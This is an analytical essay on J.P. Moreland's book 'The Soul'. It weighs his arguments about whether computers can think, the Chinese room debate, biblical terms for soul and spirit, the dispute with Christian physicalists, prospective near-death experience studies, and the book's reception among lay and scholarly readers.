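Searle knows no Chinese. He imagines himself alone in a room while people outside slip Chinese characters under the door. A program, written out as instructions he can follow, tells him which characters to pass back, and he matches them only by shape. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes it, his answers are good enough to convince those outside that the room contains a Chinese speaker. His reasoning runs as follows:

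1. The man follows the program correctly and does not understand Chinese.
2. A computer running the program has nothing, simply as a computer, that the man lacks.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The systems reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains, is that Searle is looking at the wrong agent. The man is like the processor in a computer, and if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, instructions and stored symbols. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Some critics reply that there might then be two minds in one body, and that the English speaker wouldn't necessarily know what the Chinese speaker understood. Searle's story doesn't rule this out, though it sounds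 strange.

According to the robot reply, the symbols lack meaning because nothing connects them to the world. If the computer were put in a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for a hamburger could be linked to hamburgers. Searle replied that the camera would only send the man more symbols, and that the man could move the robot's arms by following the instructions without knowing it. Searle also pointed out that his critics had conceded that a program is not enough for understanding, since they now required causal contact with the world as well.

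Searle was not a dualist. He thought that brains produce consciousness through their biology, much as stomachs digest food, and that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think. Moreland recalls that Searle had defended physicalism at the National Institutes of Health before Moreland himself went there to argue for the soul. No step of Searle's argument requires a soul. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, its wider target is functionalism, which many physicalists also reject. The argument is also more about understanding than feeling, and a robot might conceivably have the consciousness of a dog without understanding any language.

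### Could a machine have a soul?

*The Soul* contains very little about computers. Chapter 1 lists them with carbon atoms, brains and billiard balls as examples of material objects. In chapter 3, by the reader's notes, Moreland says that a radio doesn't know what it is like to hear beautiful music, and concludes from the Chinese room that minds think while computers imitate thinking. These remarks suggest an argument, though he never sets it out:

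1. A computer is a material object. (*Moreland, chapter 1*)
2. No physical state is about anything or has a felt quality. (*Moreland, chapter 3, as the notes report it*)
3. Anything that thinks has states that are about something. (*inference*)
4. A computer has only physical states, and no soul goes with it. (*inference*)
5. So computers do not think, although they can imitate thinking. (*Moreland's conclusion; the route to it is inference*)

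The fourth line needs the most support. Brains are on the same list of material objects, and Moreland doesn't believe that brains think either. He believes that people think because each of them is a soul with a brain. So the fact that circuits are physical doesn't show that computers don't think, any more than the fact that brains are physical shows that people don't. He also has to show that computers don't have souls.

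His own rule for recognising minds makes this harder. In chapter 3 he says that we know other people have minds by observing their behaviour and comparing it with our own. In chapter 4 he applies the rule to animals. We can't look inside a dog's consciousness, so we credit it with whatever faculties are needed to explain its behaviour. He concludes that animals have souls with sensations, emotions and desires, and in some cases thoughts and beliefs. He denies them free will, moral awareness, abstract thought, language and the ability to reflect on their own states. A chatbot can discuss arithmetic, the concept of truth and what it said a minute ago, so it would rank above a dog if behaviour were all that mattered.

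Moreland could point to the word "required". Engineers built the chatbot and trained it on human writing, so we can explain its conversation without supposing it has a soul. This reply is sensible, but a neuroscientist may hope to explain a dog's behaviour without a soul too, by its nerves and muscles. Moreland can't answer that the dog makes free choices that have no physical explanation, because he thinks dogs lack free will. He would have to rely on the dog's likeness to us in body as well as behaviour.

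His Thomistic substance dualism offers a better answer. On that view a soul gives a body its life, and computers aren't alive. In a 2025 discussion summarised by Mind Matters News, he illustrates his distinction between living things and aggregates by saying that a severed hand is no longer really a hand. A chip removed from a computer, by contrast, is still a chip. He also compares the soul to a computer program, because it contains the information that directs one part of the body to grow into eyes and another into hands. This comparison doesn't help his claim that computers lack souls, though he can reply that a program comes from outside the machine while a soul belongs to the organism's nature.

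Other dualists can't use this answer so easily, because belief in souls alone doesn't rule out artificial minds. If an immaterial self arises from a working brain, as emergent dualists believe, then one might also arise from a machine organised in the same way. That depends on whether the brain's organisation or its living tissue produces the self, which emergent dualism by itself doesn't settle. A Cartesian dualist, who thinks that only cause and effect joins a mind to its body, has no obvious reason to deny that God could join a mind to a robot. Moreland does have reasons to reject emergent dualism, which he and Rickabaugh argue against in their 2023 book.

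In *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, Eric Olson (2019) asks what would be doing the thinking if programming a computer produced thought. It might be the whole computer, some part of it or the program, but he finds no satisfying answer. Moreland insists throughout chapter 4 that thoughts need an owner. Olson makes the same demand, though he thinks that we are animals and the difficulty he raises doesn't depend on souls.

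### Moreland's later statements on AI

In June 2020 Moreland joined the biologists Joshua Swamidass and Nathan Lents for a live conversation at Peaceful Science, which advertised the event with the question of whether artificial intelligence could ever have a mind. On the Peaceful Science forum afterwards, one participant wondered whether a near-perfect artificial copy of a human brain would be a golem. The participant also complained that no evidence could count against the view that AI can't have a mind, but added that this was probably true of the opposite view too.

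According to Mind Matters' *Of AI and Aliens*, Moreland told the interviewer Sean McDowell in 2023 that AI lacks understanding and cannot be conscious, but that people will be tempted to treat it as if it were. He worried that they would come to prefer artificial worship services and artificial sexual partners to real ones.

Moreland gave his reasons at greater length in the Biola interview. He said that there is nothing it is like to be a computer and that its electrical states are "just the firing of electricity". He compared machine learning to bending a metal rod repeatedly until it tends to take a certain shape. The rod has acquired a disposition but hasn't learned anything, whereas a child learning grammar masters concepts and can reason with them. He responded to the suggestion that machines might serve as therapists or pastors by saying that a machine can't love anyone or feel compassion,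 because matter isn't capable of such states. It can only produce a response that has statistically tended to help, and the patient may benefit even though the machine doesn't know it has asked a question.

The rod is a poor comparison because it can only repeat the bend, while a trained language model can respond to sentences nobody has written before. Moreland's account of the therapist also wrongly suggests that such a model simply picks from stored replies. These mistakes don't affect his central claim that no amount of skill constitutes experience. That claim relies on his premise that matter can't be conscious, which he had already argued for without mentioning computers. *The Substance of Consciousness* discusses artificial intelligence in only about two pages of its final chapter, between transhumanism and virtual reality, as a research project for dualists.

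### Recent views on conscious machines

Some dualists now see an argument for their view in AI. Pruss (2025), in *Octopuses, aliens, squirrels and AI*, says he has been "toying with" one. It assumes that octopuses are conscious, that squirrels are conscious, that technologically advanced aliens would be conscious, and that current language models are not. Functionalism is the materialist's best option for explaining consciousness in such different creatures. But the models probably have more sophisticated general intelligence than squirrels, so a functionalism broad enough to include squirrels would also include the models, whereas dualists can accept all four assumptions.

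Some materialists share Moreland's doubt that today's computers are conscious, without believing in souls. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness. He ties consciousness to life, which octopuses, squirrels and aliens have and language models lack. He differs from Moreland about future systems. The blog *Meditations on Digital Minds* notes that he is open to consciousness in artificial systems that are in some relevant sense alive.

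In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says that advanced AI systems might be as richly conscious as human beings within five to thirty years, but that experts don't know whether they will be. In a chapter of an October 2025 draft, he argues against using introspection or conceptual analysis to establish which features are essential to consciousness. Moreland's arguments depend on such methods, especially in chapter 3. If Schwitzgebel is right, those arguments can't show whether a machine is conscious.

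Christians needn't share Moreland's certainty either. The Catholic philosopher James Madden states his own position in the title of an essay, *Computers Are Probably Not Conscious, But Nobody Knows Why*. He discusses Descartes, who thought it practically impossible to build a machine that could deal with every new situation as flexibly as people do. Engineers could prove Descartes wrong by building such a machine, but this wouldn't refute Moreland, who would say that any machine, however flexible, was only imitating thought.

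## Scripture, near-death reports and the book's reception

Chapter 2 of *The Soul* is for Christian readers who also want to know what the Bible teaches about the soul. Moreland concludes that in the Bible a human being functions as a unity but consists of two things, a body and a soul. He had already made much the same case in a magazine article, *Restoring the Soul to Christianity* (Moreland, 2001).

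### Soul and spirit in the Old Testament

Older English Bibles translate the Hebrew word *nephesh* as "soul". Moreland counts 754 occurrences. The word can mean a throat (Isaiah 5:14), a neck (Psalm 105:18) or a corpse (Numbers 5:2), as well as life, desire or emotion. Moreland relies most on passages in which the nephesh leaves at death or comes back. Rachel's departs as she dies in childbirth (Genesis 35:18), and a dead boy's returns when Elijah prays for him (1 Kings 17:21–22).

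"Life" fits these passages as well as "soul" does, and when we say that someone lost her life, we don't mean that it went somewhere. Moreland replies that God has a nephesh too, and since God has no body, the word must sometimes mean an immaterial self. But the biblical writers also describe God as having an arm and nostrils, which few readers take literally.

Another common view is that "my nephesh" often just means "me". Moreland answers that this would be a figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole, and that such a figure depends on the part being real. An officer who shouts "All hands on deck!" wants whole sailors, but the phrase works because sailors have hands. Moreland is right that the part must be real, but it needn't be a soul. If the basic sense of nephesh is throat or breath, the figure shows only that people have throats and breath.

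Moreland also appeals to the Septuagint, the ancient Greek translation of the Hebrew Bible. In a passage that a Goodreads reviewer quotes, he writes that its translators always rendered nephesh as *psyche* and never as *bios*, which he takes to mean merely biological life. "Always" is too strong, since they rendered it as "bodies" in Genesis 36:6, where it refers to the members of Esau's household. The choice of *psyche* doesn't prove much either, because the word can simply mean life, while *bios* often means a livelihood, as when the poor widow in Mark 12:44 gives away all she has to live on.

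The other main word is *ruach*, usually "spirit", which can also mean wind, breath or mood. Moreland's best example is Ezekiel's valley of dry bones, where God rebuilds the bodies, then adds ruach to make them live. Moreland argues that what God adds does not arise from matter. That is a fair reading, but in the story the ruach comes from the four winds, and nothing suggests that each body gets back the particular spirit that once did its thinking. Elsewhere ruach means the seat of emotion or will. Moreland counts those uses as evidence for dualism "if dualist arguments are successful", so they depend on the philosophical arguments and can't support them.

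The Bible's stories about the dead are better evidence than its vocabulary. The dead live on as shades in Sheol, the underworld, where they are mostly inactive but sometimes wake and talk (Isaiah 14:9–10). The law forbids Israelites to consult them, and in 1 Samuel 28 a medium calls up the dead prophet Samuel, who speaks to King Saul. Moreland reasonably infers that the Israelites believed in some conscious life after death. But Samuel appears as an old man wrapped in a robe, which sounds more like a ghost than like the soul described in chapter 4, which has no parts and does not extend in space.

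### Between death and resurrection

Moreland's strongest biblical argument concerns the time between death and the resurrection, which theologians call the intermediate state. The New Testament writers expect God to raise the dead at the end of the age. If people are conscious before then, while their bodies lie in the grave, they can exist without those bodies.

Moreland argues that Jesus and Paul both sided with the Pharisees, a Jewish movement that believed in resurrection and, he says, in a bodiless life between death and resurrection. In Matthew 22:23–33 their rivals, the Sadducees, who denied the resurrection, try to make it look absurd by asking whose wife a woman will be if she has married seven brothers in turn. Jesus reminds them that God said "I am the God of Abraham" long after Abraham's death, and adds that God is the God of the living. Moreland stresses the present tense and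 concludes that Abraham is alive now. But the Sadducees had asked about resurrection, so Jesus may mean that God will be faithful to Abraham by raising him.

In Acts 23:6–9 Paul tells a council of Pharisees and Sadducees that he is a Pharisee, on trial for his hope in the resurrection. Some Pharisees then suggest that a spirit or an angel may have spoken to him. According to the notes on Thinking to Believe, Moreland thinks Paul was trying to convince them that he had heard from someone who had died. But Paul believed that Jesus had risen bodily, so he would not have regarded Jesus as a disembodied soul. Paul also mentions only the resurrection as common ground, and he could share that hope without accepting everything else the Pharisees believed.

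Their beliefs are uncertain. Much of the evidence comes from the historian Josephus, and Green (2008), in *Body, Soul, and Human Life*, asks whether Josephus exaggerated their dualism to suit educated Greek and Roman readers.

Other passages support Moreland's view better. On the cross Jesus tells a dying criminal, "today you will be with me in Paradise" (Luke 23:43). Paul writes of being away from the body and at home with the Lord (2 Corinthians 5:8). He also describes a vision and says he doesn't know whether he was in his body at the time (2 Corinthians 12:2–4). Moreland points out that, whichever was true, Paul thought he might have left his body, so he didn't think he was his body.

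### The Christian physicalists' reply

Nancey Murphy, a philosopher at Fuller Theological Seminary, thinks the biblical writers never asked Moreland's question. In *Do Humans Have Souls?*, Murphy (2013) borrows a distinction from the New Testament scholar James Dunn. A "partitive" account lists the parts that make up a person, as many Greek philosophers tried to do. An "aspective" account describes the whole person from a certain angle. On the aspective reading, when Paul contrasts flesh with spirit, he means two ways of living. When Murphy asks audiences whether humans have one part, two or three, she includes a fourth answer, "I don't understand why you're asking", which she believes the biblical writers would have chosen.

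She uses the Septuagint, which Moreland cites in his favour, to explain how Christians could have misread the Bible for centuries. It replaced Hebrew words with Greek ones that philosophers used for the parts of a person, and later Christians understood them in the philosophers' sense. In Genesis 2:7, for example, older translations have man becoming "a living soul", while recent ones have "a living being". In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer of her earlier book *Bodies and Souls or Spirited Bodies* was convinced by her argument that the Bible has no single account of human nature.

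Murphy is persuasive about the vocabulary but less so about Paul's vision. Paul wonders whether he was out of his body, so he would surely have understood why she was asking.

She concludes only that Scripture does not rule out physicalism. She accepts that a conscious intermediate state seems to require a soul, and notes that Calvin and the Catholic Church made that state a matter of doctrine. Her own Anabaptist tradition never treated it as essential. She and Moreland therefore largely agree about what such a state would imply, but disagree about whether Christians have to believe in it.

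Joel Green, a New Testament scholar at the same seminary, calls his view "monism". He thinks the biblical writers don't fit any of the philosophers' precise categories but present the person as a single whole who really dies and whom God later raises. Physicalists then have to explain why the person God raises is the one who died and not a copy. Rae, who wrote *Body and Soul* with Moreland, reviewed Green's book in 2009 and reports that Green appeals to a person's relationships and life story but admits the matter is a mystery. Rae objects that relationships and stories change at least as much as bodies do, and that a life story must already belong to someone. This is a real philosophical difficulty for Green, but it isn't evidence of what Paul meant.

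Moreland made a harsher charge when he told the Evangelical Philosophical Society that Christian physicalism is "eisegesis", or reading one's own ideas into a text. He thinks its defenders want to spare Christians the embarrassment of a dualism that science has supposedly undermined. Rae likewise complained that neuroscience was driving Green's interpretation. In his published reply, Green said that biblical scholars had reached monist readings over the past century without any help from neuroscience. His book supports this, since it opens with the German scholar Rudolf Bultmann, who was arguing by the early 1950s that, for Paul, a human being is a body rather than having one. Green also turns the charge around, suggesting that Christians took the immaterial soul from Greek philosophy and read it into the Bible.

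Moreland's suspicion has some basis, because Murphy says she took up the subject to prevent a conflict between Christianity and science. She doesn't want neurobiology courses to drive young people out of the church. But Moreland worries about the same students, and we can't tell from either writer's motive who understands Paul better.

Cooper (2009) gives a more useful reply in *Exaggerated Rumors of Dualism's Demise*. He goes through Green's readings of Luke, Acts and the letters to Corinth and argues that these texts do imply dualism. Cooper and Green later wrote for the same reference book, and Oldhoff thought they were discussing different things there. Green was writing about the word "soul" as a translation of psyche, while Cooper was asking whether the biblical writers assumed that souls exist, whatever they called them. If Cooper's question is the right one, the passages about the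 dead matter far more than any count of Hebrew words.

Green and Rae also disagree about whether Christians would have to be dualists if the biblical writers were. Rae argued in his review that the biblical writers' view of human nature was part of their message. Green answered that Jesus's saying about the eye as the lamp of the body still makes its point even though it relies on a mistaken ancient theory of vision.

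### Near-death experiences

Some people who come close to death report that they left their bodies, watched the doctors from above or met dead relatives. In chapter 4, Moreland uses these reports to help show that a person *could* exist without a body, as the modal argument requires. In chapter 5, he treats them as evidence that people actually do, describing two cases and calling the reports "quite substantial" evidence for heaven and hell. He went further in his 2014 interview with the Evangelical Philosophical Society, saying that the literature provides "overwhelming evidence for the existence of a soul".

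He added that he doesn't accept the doctrinal ideas in every account. That isn't unreasonable, since a patient could be right about having left his body and wrong about what he met. But if Moreland thinks some patients were wrong about what they met, he needs a reason to trust them about having left their bodies. The best reason would be that a patient had correctly described something he could not have learned in any ordinary way.

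Researchers have looked for such cases among cardiac arrest survivors in prospective studies, which enrol patients as the arrests happen instead of collecting stories from volunteers years later. Three of these studies give a good idea of the evidence.

| Study | Patients | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Pim van Lommel and colleagues, 2001 | 344 survivors in ten Dutch hospitals | 62 (18 percent) reported a near-death experience |
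| Sam Parnia and colleagues, 2014 | 2,060 arrests in 15 hospitals; 140 survivors interviewed, 101 of them in full | Nine had a near-death experience; two of these nine also recalled seeing and hearing events during resuscitation |
| Sam Parnia and colleagues, 2023 | 567 arrests in 25 hospitals; 53 survivors, 28 interviewed | 11 had memories suggesting consciousness; six of these resembled a classic near-death experience |

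Van Lommel's team found no link between near-death experiences and how long the heart had stopped or which drugs the patient had received. They argued that a lack of oxygen could not be the whole explanation, because then most patients should have had such an experience. Their paper contains a famous story about a man who, a week after his resuscitation, recognised the nurse who had removed his dentures and knew where the nurse had put them. However, the nurse reported this during a pilot phase, and the researchers had not set up any test of what the man could see.

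For the 2014 study, Parnia's team tested whether patients could see from above by putting pictures on high shelves, visible only from the ceiling. But 78 percent of the cardiac arrests happened in places without a shelf, including those of both patients who recalled seeing events. One of the two was too ill for a further interview. The other, a man of 57, accurately described people in the room and an automated voice telling staff to shock him. His case is the best in these studies, and the researchers thought he might have been aware for about three minutes when they would have expected no brain function. But if his brain was still working a little, he could have heard the voice normally.

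In the 2023 study, staff showed images on a tablet near the patient's head and played the names of three fruits through headphones. None of the 28 survivors identified the images, and one identified the fruits. The team also recorded brain activity, and in some patients found nearly normal rhythms as much as an hour into resuscitation. They could not match these recordings to anyone's memories, but the brain can be active during chest compressions even when the heart has stopped.

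Only the Dutch study existed when Moreland spoke of overwhelming evidence, and none of the three studies justifies the phrase. They show that a substantial minority of survivors report vivid experiences, but not when those experiences happened. It could have been as the patient lost consciousness, during resuscitation or on waking. The philosopher Gary Habermas, who wrote an earlier book on the afterlife with Moreland, thinks some cases occur after measurable brain activity has stopped. Oldhoff reports that Michael Marsh, writing in the *Companion* that Moreland co-edited, argues against Habermas and looks for explanations in the brain.

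Relying on these reports also makes it harder for Moreland to keep neuroscience out of the debate. A patient's testimony supports the existence of a soul only if the patient's brain was not working at the time, and establishing that requires neuroscience.

A confirmed case would also refute Moreland's claim that physicalism and the two kinds of dualism are empirically equivalent. If someone saw a hidden picture while his brain was inactive, that would be as much evidence against mere property dualism as against physicalism, because on both views the brain has the experiences. If success would count so strongly for the soul, repeated failure in fair tests must count at least a little against it. So far very few survivors have had a real chance to pass such a test, so the failures are only weak evidence.

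Moreland could deny that a soul should be able to pass such a test. In The Gospel Coalition's notes on the book, he says that the soul's faculty of sight is inoperative when the eyes are defective. But then it is unclear how a patient with closed eyes could see the room from the ceiling. Perhaps the soul no longer needs eyes once it leaves the body, though that fits poorly with his account of the intermediate state in Scripture as conscious but diminished.

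### Lay readers

Some sympathetic readers also doubted the near-death evidence. On Goodreads, an Italian reviewer who liked several of the philosophical arguments found it hardly credible. Another reviewer thought Moreland gave it an odd amount of weight and hoped nobody needed it to believe in the soul.

Most readers there liked the book. A saved copy of the page, with reviews up to August 2025, has 272 ratings and 45 reviews. Eighty-eight readers gave five stars, 124 gave four, 45 gave three, ten gave two and five gave one, for an average of about 4.03. People who choose a book by a Christian apologist are likely to agree with him already, so these figures are better evidence of how well it serves its intended audience than of whether its arguments work.

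Readers disagreed most about how hard the book is. One called it the most accessible book on the topic, and another an excellent popular-level introduction. But a Christian reader who believes in the soul took years to finish it and described one section as "complete gobbledegook". In Wheeler Reviews' *Nonfiction Review* (2016), a blogger who received a free copy praised the chapter summaries and definitions but thought the book was for "high-academic intellectuals". Both mention Moreland's warning that one section is difficult, and the blogger took his advice and skipped it. Judging by the book's outline, readers may have disagreed because Moreland begins with everyday examples such as dogs and leaves but is distinguishing five kinds of reduction by the later part of chapter 3.

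A few Goodreads reviewers objected to the arguments themselves. One who believes in the soul thought Moreland's case for it fails because he presents weak versions of rival views and ties the soul to particular theories of consciousness and free will. Another wanted a reply to idealism. Several Christians disliked the final chapter, because it seemed rushed or because it assumes a view of free will that Calvinists reject.

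Much of the warmest praise comes from people close to Moreland or his cause. Craig, in *Book Review on J.P. Morelands “The Soul”*, calls the book "a wonderful primer" and recommends it to college students. He discloses that he took four classes from Moreland, and even so he found the book challenging. Justin Taylor's summary for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, presents the book as questions and answers and does not assess it. Taylor gives four of the five arguments for the soul, leaving out free will, and reports that neuroscientific data are "simply irrelevant", a stronger claim than chapter 1's "largely irrelevant". The Evangelical Philosophical Society's interviewer asked about the book's place in Moreland's career and did not press him on its arguments.

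### Scholars

A web search found no reviews of *The Soul* in academic journals, which isn't surprising for a short book aimed at laypeople. Philosophers who want to argue with Moreland have more detailed works to choose from. Publishers Weekly's review of *Body & Soul*, his book with Rae, calls it a "weighty tome", and Green cites that book when he lists defenders of a dualist reading of the Bible. Tim Bayne's rebuttal addresses Moreland's academic essay on the unity of consciousness, and the exchanges over Merricks and Bailey took place in technical papers. None of this is an independent scholarly assessment of *The Soul*, although its main arguments appear in fuller form in those works.

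In 2024 Robert Lawrence Kuhn, the creator of the television series *Closer to Truth*, published a large academic survey classifying more than 200 theories of consciousness. His stated aim was to collect theories, not judge them. The online version's entry on Moreland cites *The Soul* for his account of how the soul gives the body its form and value, but cites his academic publications of 2018 and 2023 for the definition of substance dualism and the arguments for it. *Murphy's Non-Reductive Physicalism*, another Closer to Truth entry, explains Murphy's view that Christians have misread the Bible as teaching dualism.
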